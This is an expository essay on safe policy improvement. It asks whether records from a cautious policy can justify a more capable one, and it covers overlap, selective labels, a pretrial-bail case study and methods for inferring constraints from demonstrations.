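# Can Safety Knowledge Learned from Cautious Behavior Justify More Capable Behavior?

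## The question and the ideas it needs

Safe policy improvement is the problem of deciding whether to replace an older, trusted policy with a newer one, based on data the older policy produced. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as a hospital's dosing protocol or the software that steers a delivery robot. Usually, the cautious policy, π0, has been running for a while, so there is a record of what it did and what went wrong, and its users accept the risk it carries. The candidate policy, π1, looks better but has never run.

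The question is hard because it concerns π1, but the record comes from π0. If π1 behaved exactly as π0 did, the record would be enough to answer the question, but the change would bring no benefit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the task as answering "what if" questions. To do better than the recorded behavior, a policy must at some point act differently, and the record may contain little or nothing about what happens then.

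Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, a paper on how far a new policy may depart from a trusted one, write the aim as an optimization under a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(X,A)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(X,A)] \le \alpha$$

Here $X$ is the situation, $A$ is the action that the policy π draws in that situation, $r$ is the reward, and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how badly the action breaks the rules. The risk tolerance α is the highest risk the user will accept. Any existing policy can serve as the starting policy, even one that picks actions uniformly at random, as long as its risk is at most α. According to the paper, however, the resulting guarantee is only as strong as the user's actual knowledge of what is safe.

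### Where the question arose

Part of the question comes from work on safe exploration. A learning system has to try actions whose consequences it does not yet understand, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) pointed out that outside a video game, a bad action can destroy the system or trap it in a state it cannot leave. Designers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid. One remedy the paper lists is to build a baseline policy from demonstrations and limit how far later exploration strays from it.

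Another part comes from reinforcement learning, the training of policies by reward, in settings where trial and error is too risky. Hospitals cannot treat patients with a partly trained policy, as Levine and colleagues observe, but they do have records of past treatments. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record like this, without trying new actions until training is finished. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, had already developed a procedure for deciding from old data whether to adopt a new policy.

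The remaining part comes from robotics. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) asked whether a robot could work out an unstated rule by watching people who follow it. The field that studies this question is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, or inverse constraint learning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) review it in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

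### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot picks one of three speeds for each trip. A trip is a violation if the robot hits an obstacle. The operator has a log of 1,000 trips under the cautious policy.

| Speed | Probability under π0 | Probability under π1 | Logged trips | Violations | Deliveries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.90 | 0.20 | 900 | 9 | 10 |
| Medium | 0.09 | 0.50 | 90 | 3 | 14 |
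| Fast | 0.01 | 0.30 | 10 | 2 | 18 |

The log has 14 violations, so the logged risk is 1.4%, which the operator finds acceptable. The candidate would deliver more per hour because it seldom drives slowly. But only ten of the logged trips were fast, and two of those ended in a collision. The operator wants the extra deliveries and has to decide how much it can infer about the candidate's risk from ten fast trips.

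### Constraint, risk and safe set

A constraint is a condition that behavior must satisfy, such as not hitting an obstacle. Researchers formalize it strictly or leniently, and the choice can change whether the same record is acceptable. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses the strict version, a hard constraint. It assigns a cost of one to unsafe states and zero to safe ones, and requires a policy's total expected cost to be zero. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the lenient version, which requires only that the expected cost stay below a limit. It also caps how far the new policy may diverge from the one that produced the data. The delivery robot violated the hard constraint 14 times under its cautious policy, so whether its record can justify more capable behavior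 is an open question only if the limit is above zero.

Risk is the expected rate or size of violations under a policy. Because it is an average, it can be low overall and still high in some situations. A collision rate of 1.4%, for example, is compatible with almost no collisions on quiet streets and many outside one school. Prinster and colleagues note the same limitation in their own guarantee. They write that it is suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, and is less informative about whether a single action is safe in a particular case.

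The safe set consists of the states, actions or policies that someone judges to satisfy the constraint. A state can satisfy a constraint in different senses. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates the states that satisfy the constraint now from those in which a given policy will keep satisfying it. A robot moving fast two metres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but it may already be too late to brake. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, use a definition from control engineering: a state is safe if some way of steering from there avoids failure permanently, even under the worst disturbance. By this definition, a plane diving toward the ground can be in a safe state if the pilot can still pull out.

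Whether a state is safe depends partly on which policy is driving and what brakes the car has. Even if the cautious policy π0 had no trouble at certain street corners, the more capable policy π1 might.

### Support, overlap and likelihood ratio

The support of a policy is the set of actions or states to which it gives more than zero probability. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) say in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that an old policy has full support for a new one when any action the new policy might take in a given situation also had some chance under the old one. Where this fails, the old policy's log has what they call blind spots, because it contains no information on how the missing actions turn out. Collecting more data with the old policy does not fill them.

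Unlike support, which either holds or doesn't, overlap is the degree to which the cautious record contains what the candidate would do. In the delivery robot example, π0 has full support for π1, but the overlap at high speed is only ten trips. Statistical guarantees depend on the degree of overlap. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies the choice of whether to treat a person, and assumes that each option had at least some minimum probability κ in the old data for every kind of person. Its bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one has κ² in the denominator, so halving κ makes the bound four times as loose.

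*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) lists the usual reasons for poor overlap. Actions may lie on a continuous scale, so no record could contain them all. Situations may differ in too many respects. Or the people in charge may have left an option untried because of cost, ethical concerns, or oversight. The designers of a cautious policy deliberately kept fast trips rare because those trips looked dangerous, so the record has the least data where the doubt about the candidate is greatest.

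The likelihood ratio, $\pi_1(a \mid x)/\pi_0(a \mid x)$, is the candidate's probability of an action divided by the cautious policy's probability of it. A ratio above one means the candidate would take the action more often. Multiplying each logged loss by this ratio and averaging the results gives an estimate of the candidate's risk from the cautious policy's data. If the cautious policy never took an action, the ratio's denominator is zero and the log contains no losses to reweight for that action. In the robot example, the ratio is largest for fast trips, so the rarest trips in the log get the most weight.

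### Three claims in one good record

People who cite a cautious policy's good record to defend a new policy are usually making three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the cautious policy was safe, that someone knows the constraint it obeyed, and that the new policy will obey the same constraint.

The record bears most directly on whether the cautious policy was safe, which the operator checks by counting the violations and comparing their rate with α. For Thomas and colleagues, calling a policy safe means stating a belief about it given the data so far, and another thousand trips might bring a different count. A record with some violations can be more informative than one with none. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* deals with data that contain no unsafe samples, and its method needs a separate description of the constraint because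 the data alone do not show where the danger begins.

A constraint is hard to identify when the only evidence is good behavior. Chou and colleagues give a small example, a five-by-five grid in which a U-shaped set of cells is forbidden. Before any demonstration there are 2²⁵ possible forbidden sets, more than 33 million. Four safe demonstrations cut that to 256. The researchers then assumed that the demonstrator always takes the shortest permitted path, so any shorter path must cross a forbidden cell. That left three candidate sets, which no further task of this kind could have distinguished. Qadri and colleagues add that the constraint a learner infers depends on what the demonstrator was able to do, and may include places from which a nimbler machine could escape unharmed.

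Predicting whether the candidate will obey the constraint requires an assumption, usually called covariate shift, that the mix of actions changes while the same rule still governs the outcome of each action. Prinster and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because the operator knows exactly how each candidate would distribute its actions, and that distribution is the only difference between the past and the future if the environment stays the same. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is more critical, calling the assumption very strong and untestable and warning that a system could fail silently. In the delivery robot's case, the cautious policy draws the speed at random, with the same probabilities on every trip, so the ten fast trips are a fair sample of the routes. If a dispatcher had allowed high speed only on empty roads, those ten trips would make fast driving look safer than it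 is.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. The robot's operator knows the rule about obstacles because he or she wrote it, but knowing the rule doesn't make fast trips safer. Someone with no theory of the constraint can still estimate the candidate's risk, provided the log marks each violation.

### Two ways to be wrong

The operator can permit a candidate that is unsafe or forbid one that is safe.

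Unsafe policies often get permission because the data happen to make them look safe. Thomas and colleagues let the user set a performance floor and a probability δ, and promise that their algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. (Performance here means reward, so collisions count only if they lower it.) If each test has an error rate of δ, testing two candidates on the same data can raise the chance of passing a bad one to 2δ. With hundreds of candidates, the problem is far worse. Prinster and colleagues describe the temptation to estimate every candidate's risk and choose the boldest that still looks safe. This favors candidates whose estimates happen to understate their risk. Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem by using a fifth of the data to pick a single candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found"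 and the old policy stays in place.

Wrong refusal comes from tests that are too weak or too strict. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) argue that existing safety checks often lack the statistical power to detect a real improvement, so users return to the baseline more often than necessary. A simulation by Thomas and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They computed a lower bound on the mean of a skewed distribution across 100,000 trials, with samples of 20 to 2,000, and allowed the bound to be wrong 5% of the time. The method with no simplifying assumptions was never wrong, which means its bound was much lower than necessary, and a bound that low rejects good policies. A bootstrap method, which resamples the data to estimate the uncertainty, had an error rate close to the permitted 5%, though it can exceed that for some distributions.

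Collisions appear in the log if the operator wrongly permits the candidate, but if the operator wrongly refuses it, the robot keeps making slow trips and the log contains no evidence that refusing was a mistake. Refusal also keeps the overlap thin, so next year's decision will be no better informed than this year's.

A new policy can also be used in only some cases. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) keeps the baseline's behavior for combinations of state and action that appear too rarely in the data, and lets the new policy differ elsewhere. Sawarni and colleagues let a policy abstain case by case and defer to a safe default or a human expert. In both approaches, someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

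An operator facing this decision should first check what the record contains, then infer the constraint if nobody has written it down, and test whether it still holds for a new task or a more capable agent. A learned safe region can filter out dangerous actions, and training can keep the candidate close to the data. The next steps are to estimate the candidate's risk, limit how far it can depart from the cautious policy, and gradually widen that limit while monitoring the candidate. The same steps apply to language models, with some difficulties specific to them.

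## Checking what the record of cautious behavior covers

Even a long log of cautious behavior with almost no violations can contain no information about the actions a candidate would add. Before applying any method to the log, the operator should check whether it includes the probability of each action, whether it includes violations as well as successes, how varied the tasks were, and whether the cautious policy ever came close to the limit.

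The probabilities matter because they form the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If the delivery robot's software stored "fast, probability 0.01" with each fast trip, the operator can reweight the log later. If it stored only "fast", the operator has to estimate the probability, which works only if the log contains everything that influenced the choice. The log is often missing some of those influences when a person made the choice. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that people may act on "intangibles" that never enter the record.

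Violations can be missing from a log because of how it was kept. A log kept for billing, for example, might list only completed deliveries, which can't yield a collision rate however many there are. The record also needs variety, because overlap has to hold in each kind of situation. Ten fast trips on dry roads don't show whether fast trips are safe in the rain. Finally, the record can't locate the safety limit if the robot never came near it. If the robot always stayed five metres from every obstacle, its log is equally consistent with a safe distance of four metres and one of half a metre. Methods that infer constraints therefore need demonstrators who operate close to those constraints.

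### When the cautious rule leaves nothing to chance

The robot's cautious policy drew its speed at random, but many cautious policies are deterministic. A dosing protocol or an eligibility rule prescribes one action for each situation, partly so that outsiders can check it. Then $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ is one for the prescribed action and zero for every other, so there is no overlap wherever the candidate would act differently.

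If the robot had never driven fast, the log would still show a collision rate of 1% for slow trips and 3.3% for medium ones. The candidate drives slowly on 20% of trips and at medium speed on 50%, so these trips contribute 0.20 × 1% + 0.50 × 3.3%, or about 1.9%, to its risk. The other 30% are fast, and the log would contain no information on how they end. The candidate's total risk could therefore be anywhere from about 1.9%, if none of the fast trips ends in a collision, to about 31.9%, if all of them do.

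Statisticians call this partial identification, which means that the data limit a quantity to a range but can't determine its exact value. The range is 30 percentage points wide because the candidate drives fast on 30% of trips, and a million more slow trips wouldn't narrow it. Reweighting this log by likelihood ratios would give 1.9%, the most favorable value in the range, because fast trips, which are missing from the log, add no losses to the total.

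To narrow the range, the operator must either try some fast trips or assume something about them. Suppose the operator assumes that each step up in speed adds at most five percentage points to the collision rate. Fast trips then have a collision rate of at most 8.3%, and the candidate's risk is at most 4.4%. This limit is far more useful, but it depends entirely on the assumption. In the original log, two of the ten fast trips ended in a collision. If that 20% were the true rate, the candidate's risk would be 7.9%, well above the 4.4% limit.

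### Selective labels

Some cautious decisions also determine whether anyone learns the outcome. A bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court never finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from or that researchers test it against.

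D'Amour ran into the problem as a graduate student, when he consulted for a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the model rejected a loan that the loan officers had approved, he could check its decision, because the company knew whether the borrower had repaid. But when the model approved a loan that the officers had rejected, there was no repayment data. A candidate meant to do more than a cautious policy will mostly differ from it by being more lenient, and those decisions can't be checked against the cautious policy's record.

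Training a model on the accepted cases doesn't solve this. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that such a model estimates $P(Y \mid X, D=1)$, the chance of an outcome among people whom a human chose to accept, instead of $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance among everyone with the same recorded characteristics. If loan officers turned away the worst applicants for reasons that aren't in the file, the model will overestimate how likely similar applicants are to repay. Testing the model on the same data won't reveal the error because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, the test measures accuracy only among people accepted in earlier decisions. The same problem occurs in medicine, where doctors decide whom to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites earlier research in which evaluating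 a model only on tested patients substantially biased the estimate of its performance in use.

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how large the gap can be. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's decisions with the recommendations of an algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment. Both chose between cash bail and release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In 943 cases the judge decided without seeing the recommendation. In 195 of them, the algorithm recommended cash bail but the judge chose a signature bond, so the researchers could observe what the arrestee did after release. In another 89 cases (9.4%), the judge demanded cash bail but the algorithm recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows what the arrestee would have done if released on one.

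D'Amour works out what those cases do to a comparison of the two. If $\ell$ is the cost of demanding bail needlessly, relative to the cost of releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear, the difference in their error costs lies in a range of width

$$(1+\ell)\,\Pr(\text{judge demands bail, algorithm would not}).$$

With equal costs, that is about 19 percentage points. The share of unknown cases counts twice because either the judge or the algorithm was wrong in each one. The researchers narrowed the range by adding the cases in which the judge had seen the recommendation. They found that the algorithm alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crime, and that it tended to impose unnecessary bail more often. It probably helped that the algorithm was usually stricter than the judge, since the range would have been much wider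 if it had usually been more lenient.

Disagreement among decision-makers can also supply some of the missing outcomes. If applicants reach loan officers more or less at random, someone whom a strict officer would reject may get a loan from a lenient one. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on this idea. The approach cannot help where every decision-maker obeys the same prohibition. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for pretrial release, so even the most lenient judge would supply no outcomes for them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions that together make a single estimate possible. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, selection must be unrelated to the outcome, and everyone must have had some chance of selection.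 A judge who acts on information outside the record breaks the first condition.

### Improving a deterministic rule: the pretrial study

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, used the same trial to ask whether they could improve the algorithm itself without making outcomes worse. The algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, pending charges and past convictions. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and flags a risk of new violent crime at four points or more. A table then turns the results into recommendations on bail and supervision.

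The trial covered 1,891 cases before a single judge. The researchers randomized whether the judge saw the algorithm's output, but not the output itself. An arrestee with five violence points always got the flag, so the log has no five-point case without it. Standard methods divide by the probability of each recommendation, which here gives zero divided by zero. The study's supplemental appendix shows that treating the result as zero usually returns the existing rule, whatever the outcomes were.

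The researchers therefore separated what the data reveal about a new rule from what they leave open. Let $Y$ equal one if the arrestee commits no new violent crime, $u(a)$ be the benefit of that outcome under recommendation $a$, and $c(a)$ be the utility of the recommendation when the outcome is bad, which is negative if the recommendation is costly. The value of a policy π is

$$V(\pi,m)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X)\big\{u(a)\big[\pi_0(a\mid X)\,Y+(1-\pi_0(a\mid X))\,m(a,X)\big]+c(a)\big\}\Big].$$

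The formula uses the observed outcome $Y$ where the new policy agrees with the old one. Where they disagree, it uses $m(a,X)$, the unknown chance of a good outcome if a person with characteristics $X$ had received recommendation $a$.

The next step is to assume that $m$ belongs to some class of functions. One such assumption, a Lipschitz condition, is that the function cannot change by more than a fixed amount λ from one point total to the next, much like the five-point limit in the robot example. The researchers discard every function in the class that contradicts the data and call the remaining set $\mathcal{M}$. They then choose the policy with the best worst case relative to the existing rule:

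$$\pi_{\text{safe}}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\ \{V(\pi,m)-V(\pi_0)\}.$$

If the true function is in $\mathcal{M}$ and the existing rule is among the options, the chosen policy is at least as good as the existing rule. The data determine the existing rule's actual value, so its worst case equals that value. The chosen policy's worst case is at least as high, since otherwise the procedure would have kept the existing rule. The chosen policy's actual value can't be below its own worst case, so it can't be below the existing rule's actual value either.

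With a finite sample, the researchers replace each observed average by a confidence interval, which enlarges $\mathcal{M}$ and pulls the answer back toward the existing rule. The guarantee becomes

$$V(\pi_0)-V(\hat\pi)\le 6C(K-1)\Big[\max_a R_n(\Pi_a)+2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\log\tfrac{K-1}{\delta}}\Big],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy learned from the sample, $C$ is the largest utility in absolute size, $K$ is the number of possible recommendations, $n$ is the number of cases, and $R_n(\Pi_a)$ measures how easily the policies under consideration can fit random noise. It holds with a probability equal to the confidence level of the intervals minus δ. With 1,891 cases, two recommendations, δ at 5% and $C$ at only 1, the square-root term alone allows a shortfall of about 0.48, nearly half the cost of flagging one person in every case. The theorem is more useful for showing how the possible shortfall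 shrinks with more data than as a numerical promise about this trial.

Safety of this kind has a price. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy that someone who knew the true function could choose, and $u$ is the same for all recommendations, then before any sampling error

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_{\text{safe}})\le u\,W_{\mathcal{M}}\big(\pi^*(1-\pi_0)\big).$$

The width $W_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the gap between the highest and lowest average outcome that $\mathcal{M}$ allows in the cases where $\pi^*$ departs from the existing rule. More data of the same kind does not necessarily narrow this gap. A looser assumption is more likely to be true, but it widens the gap and so increases the value that could be lost through caution.

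The appendix reports a simulation, with 500 to 2,000 cases, that compares the worst-case method with the simpler approach of fitting a curve to the observed outcomes and extending it. The existing rule took one action at five levels of a variable and the other action at the remaining five. Extending a fitted polynomial to the unseen combinations of action and level led to policies much worse than the existing rule. The worst-case method improved on the rule on average, but still fell short of the best policy as the sample grew.

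### What the trial data supported

The clearest result concerned the threshold for the violence flag. The judge decided about half of the cases without seeing the algorithm's output, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could make their assumptions about the effect of showing it. That effect may vary less from person to person than crime rates do. They took λ from the data, using the largest jump in the estimated effect between neighboring point totals, which was 0.016 among people without the flag and 0.433 among people with it. They multiplied both numbers by a safety factor of up to 10.

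Because of these numbers, the data placed fairly tight limits on the possible effects of removing the flag from people with four or five points, but almost none on the effects of giving it to people with fewer than four. At 80% confidence, the data supported raising the threshold from four points to at least six, even with a safety factor of 10, as long as a violent crime was treated as no more than seven times as bad as a flag. That change would reduce the number of flagged arrestees by 95%. With a safety factor of 3 and a violent crime treated as at least 13 times as bad as a flag, the method kept the original threshold.

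The likely reason is that, in cases with five points, showing the judge the algorithm's output raised the use of cash bail by more than 30 percentage points without a meaningful change in violent crime. But λ comes from only four point totals below the threshold and three at or above it, and the guarantee doesn't apply if effects jump more sharply where there is no data.

The researchers also tried changing the points for each risk factor, assuming that the factors' effects add up. The data supported giving less weight to violent offenses and convictions, as long as a violent crime counted as less than about 14 times as bad as a flag. This finding is more fragile. A test gave some evidence that the factors interact among flagged arrestees (p = 0.067). Once the researchers allowed for interactions between pairs of factors, they could not be reasonably confident that any change to the rule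 was safe if a violent crime counted as worse than a flag. They also could not safely change the rule when they assigned the harm to the judge's actual bail decisions instead of to the flag.

The data did not support changing the rest of the algorithm. Before optimizing, the researchers computed the largest width that any policy under consideration could face, since a large value is an early sign that the record may be too thin. For the missed-court and new-crime scores, this width was at or near its maximum, because a score with six levels leaves few similar people with different scores. Data for the table of bail recommendations were also sparse, with only three cases that had both a new-crime score of 3 and a cash bail recommendation. The method kept these existing rules, but the researchers stress that a lack of evidence for changing a rule doesn't show that the rule is good.

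Their guarantee also applies only to the utility that the policymaker chose, and arrestees or crime victims may weigh the costs differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite a survey in which half of the respondents rated being assaulted as equivalent to between five days and six months in jail. Relative to one month of detention, that gives a cost ratio between one-sixth and six, which is low enough to support a change. However, they note that a flag is not detention and that a higher ratio may be appropriate.

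### A Bayesian version

A policy can be safe on average and still harm particular groups. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2025), in *Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization*, address this with a measure they call average conditional risk, the share of the population belonging to groups that would do worse under the new policy:

$$R(\pi,\pi_0)=\Pr\nolimits_X\big(\mathbb{E}[u\mid X,\pi]<\mathbb{E}[u\mid X,\pi_0]\big).$$

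In one example, one policy gives half the population a gain of 4 and the other half a loss of 2, while another gives everyone a gain of 1. Both policies have an average gain of 1, but the average conditional risk is 0.5 for the uneven policy and zero for the even one. This measure compares groups of people who share the same recorded characteristics, so it can miss harm to individuals within a group.

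The method starts with a prior, a statement of which functions are plausible, and updates it with the data instead of preparing for the worst function in a class. For each group, it computes the probability that a change would make the group worse off. It then maximizes expected value while keeping the population average of these probabilities below a limit ε, where groups with no change count as zero. This favors changes whose benefits are fairly certain. A change with an expected benefit of 10 and a variance of 100 has about a 16% chance of doing harm, while one with an expected benefit of 1 and a variance of 0.1 has a chance below 0.1%.

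Jia and colleagues applied the method to the Hamlet Evaluation System, a deterministic rule that the US military used in the Vietnam War to give each region a security score from 1 to 5. Commanders consulted the scores when choosing targets for air strikes, and a lower score meant a higher priority. With regional safety as the outcome and no limit on risk, the method raised the score of every region that had a 2 or a 3. With ε at 0.1, it raised 46.5% of the 2s and 94.5% of the 3s. With ε at 0.01, it raised 13.8% of the 2s and 1.4% of the 3s. It never moved a score by more than one step, because uncertainty grows with distance from what the military had done.

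The prior now has the same role as the function class in the pretrial study, and it can be wrong in the same way. In simulations without overlap, Jia and colleagues found that a prior favoring smoother functions extrapolated further and led to policies that harmed more groups.

### A checklist for the record

An operator can go through these items before choosing a method.

| Does the record contain... | If not, the operator cannot... |
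|---|---|
| the probability of each action? | reweight the log, unless other recorded facts allow a sound estimate of the probabilities |
| some instances of every action the candidate would take? | get a single figure for the candidate's risk without extrapolating from other actions |
| violations as well as successes? | estimate the risk of either policy |
| outcomes for cases that the cautious policy refused? | check a more lenient candidate on those cases without further assumptions |
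| everything the decision-maker knew? | assume that accepted and refused cases with the same recorded facts are alike |
| the kinds of task the candidate will face? | apply the logged violation rates to the missing kinds |
| behavior close to the limit? | locate the limit from the record alone |

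## Inferring constraints from safe demonstrations

An operator can sometimes infer an unwritten constraint from what the cautious policy avoided. Suppose a courier always walks around a courtyard, although crossing it would save four minutes. If the courier wants to save time and the gate is open, something probably forbids crossing. Avoiding longer routes is not evidence of a constraint, because a courier in a hurry would avoid them anyway.

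To draw this inference, the operator must know what the demonstrator wanted and which alternatives were available, and must assume the demonstrator was reasonably good at getting what they wanted. A courier who likes the view from the street, or who never noticed the gate, would take the same route even if no rule forbade crossing. Methods for inferring constraints differ mainly in how much of this they assume.

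### Cheaper paths as evidence

Chou and colleagues turned the courtyard argument into an algorithm. It works with costs, such as path length, instead of rewards. Given a safe demonstration $\xi^*$ that is the cheapest permitted way to do a task, every cheaper path that is physically possible must break the unknown constraint:

$$\{\xi : c(\xi) < c(\xi^*),\ \xi \text{ satisfies the known constraints}\}.$$

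The algorithm samples paths from this set by starting at one of them, moving a random distance in a random direction without leaving the set, and repeating. It then divides the space into cells and looks for a way to label each cell safe or unsafe so that every cell on a demonstrated path is safe and every lower-cost path contains at least one unsafe cell. A cell is certainly unsafe if no such labeling marks it safe, and the algorithm checks this for each cell in turn.

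A more efficient path is weak evidence when it is long, because any of its points could be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of the demonstration fixed and vary a short stretch. If only one point changes, that point must be unsafe. In their five-by-five grid, one demonstration left 262,144 possible sets of forbidden cells when they used only the safe path, but 11,648 when they also used the more efficient paths.

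They also proved that if the demonstrator moves at most a distance $\Delta x$ per step, the method can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the unsafe set. The method can attribute a violation to a single point only when every other point on the path is known to be safe, so the unsafe point must be within one step of a safe one. A robot that moves half a metre per step can learn where a pond begins but not that its middle is also water. That is enough for another robot with the same stride, which can't reach the middle without touching the edge. A candidate with a longer stride could land beyond the part that the method has marked as unsafe.

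Often the method learns even less than this. No path is shorter than a straight line, so if the cost is path length, a demonstrator who walks straight along a wall reveals nothing about the wall. The method also learns less from imperfect demonstrators. If a demonstration's cost can be up to a fraction δ higher than that of the best permitted path, only paths with a cost below $c(\xi^*)/(1+\delta)$ are certainly unsafe. In a test with people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated paths below 90% of the human's cost as unsafe, and gave those between 90% and 100% a probability of being unsafe that fell steadily to zero as the cost rose. The error in the recovered constraint was the highest in any of their experiments.

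The method did best when the constraint depended on a single known quantity. It recovered the steepest permitted slope exactly from one demonstration on hilly terrain. When the constraint depends on many quantities, the number of cells becomes too large, which Chou and colleagues consider the method's main shortcoming.

### Maximum likelihood

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the perfect demonstrator with one who usually, but not always, prefers higher rewards. If $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a path τ, and $C$ is a set of constraints, the probability that the demonstrator takes a permitted path is

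$$p(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{Z_C},$$

where $Z_C$ is the sum of $e^{r}$ over all the paths that $C$ permits. Forbidden paths have probability zero. As *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the procedure, it starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of the demonstrations. Because the demonstrations satisfy the constraints, the numerator stays the same, and a new constraint can help only by making $Z_C$ smaller. The best constraint to add is therefore the one that removes the most attractive paths nobody took.

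Suppose three routes have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the demonstrator takes the middle one on all ten trips. Without constraints, the model gives that choice a probability of 26% per trip. Forbidding the best route raises the probability to 88%, which supports the same inference as in the courtyard example. Forbidding the worst route as well raises it to 100%. But the worst route may be safe, and the demonstrator may have avoided it only because its reward was low.

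Liu and colleagues describe the usual remedy, subtracting a penalty for each added constraint. In the example, forbidding the best route adds 12.2 to the logarithm of the likelihood and forbidding the worst adds only 1.3, so a penalty of 2 would keep the first constraint and reject the second. After 100 trips, however, forbidding the worst route would add 12.7, and the same penalty would no longer reject that constraint. Whether that is a mistake depends on the demonstrator. Someone as erratic as the formula assumes would have taken the worst route about 12 times in 100, so never taking it is evidence of a constraint. A careful person would never take it, with or without a rule. More data from a careful demonstrator can therefore strengthen the evidence this method finds for a constraint that doesn't exist.

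### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, search for attractive violations by training a policy to commit them. Let $J(\pi, f)$ be the expected total of a quantity $f$ over a task under policy π. The user supplies the reward $r$ and a class of possible constraints $c$, each of which assigns higher values to worse behavior. The aim is to find the policy with the highest reward that is at least as safe as the demonstrator's policy π0 under every constraint in the class:

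$$\min_{\pi}\ J(\pi_0, r) - J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{c}\,\{J(\pi, c) - J(\pi_0, c)\} \le 0.$$

Kim and colleagues solve this as a game between a policy player and a constraint player, which are two optimization procedures with opposite goals:

1. Start with any constraint in the class.
2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while violating the current constraint no more than the demonstrator does.
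3. Choose a new constraint that the policies trained so far violate as much as possible, compared with the demonstrator. A regularization term keeps this choice from swinging too widely between rounds.
4. Repeat, and keep the constraint that performs best on validation data.

In the courtyard example, the first policy would cut across the courtyard, and the constraint player would then forbid that. The next policy might climb a fence, and so on, until every policy that outdoes the demonstrator violates the constraint.

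If the true constraint $c^*$ belongs to the class, at least one of the constraints from the game leads to a policy with

$$J(\pi, c^*) - J(\pi_0, c^*) \le \bar\epsilon\, T \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi, r) \ge J(\pi_0, r).$$

Here $T$ is the length of the task, and $\bar\epsilon$ is the constraint player's average regret, meaning how much worse its choices were than the best fixed choice in hindsight. With enough rounds, $\bar\epsilon$ approaches zero. The new policy then earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is about as safe, even if the demonstrator was not optimal. This is close to what an operator wants, but the theorem covers only the task in the demonstrations. It also doesn't identify which constraint is the good one, so the user has to rely on the validation data to choose it.

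Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot with a limit on its speed or position. The learned constraint converged to the true one with 20 demonstrated runs. They had specified in advance which part of the robot's state mattered and that the constraint was linear. When they added noise to the demonstrator's actions, the method did not recover the constraint exactly, but the resulting policy was as safe as the demonstrator and achieved higher reward.

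Kim and colleagues also compared their method with an adapted version of Chou and colleagues' method. The original method sampled whole paths, which was impractical for tasks of more than 1,000 steps, so they replaced that part with a search over policies. The error in the position constraint was 0.000 after ten rounds with their own method, compared with 0.311 for the adapted one, whose policy violated the true constraint far more.

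### Why one task forbids too much

With only one task, the constraint player can win by forbidding every state the demonstrator never visited. Policies in training usually include some randomness, so they have a small chance of visiting every reachable state. The constraint therefore separates them perfectly from the demonstrator, who never violates it. The new policy can still complete the original task by doing what the demonstrator did, but on a different task the constraint may block it from states that are actually allowed.

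Demonstrators visit different places in different tasks, and each visit shows that the place is permitted. Kim and colleagues therefore extend the game to $K$ tasks with different rewards but the same physics and the same constraint. They train one policy per task, while the constraint player must choose a single constraint for all the tasks from among those that every demonstrator satisfied.

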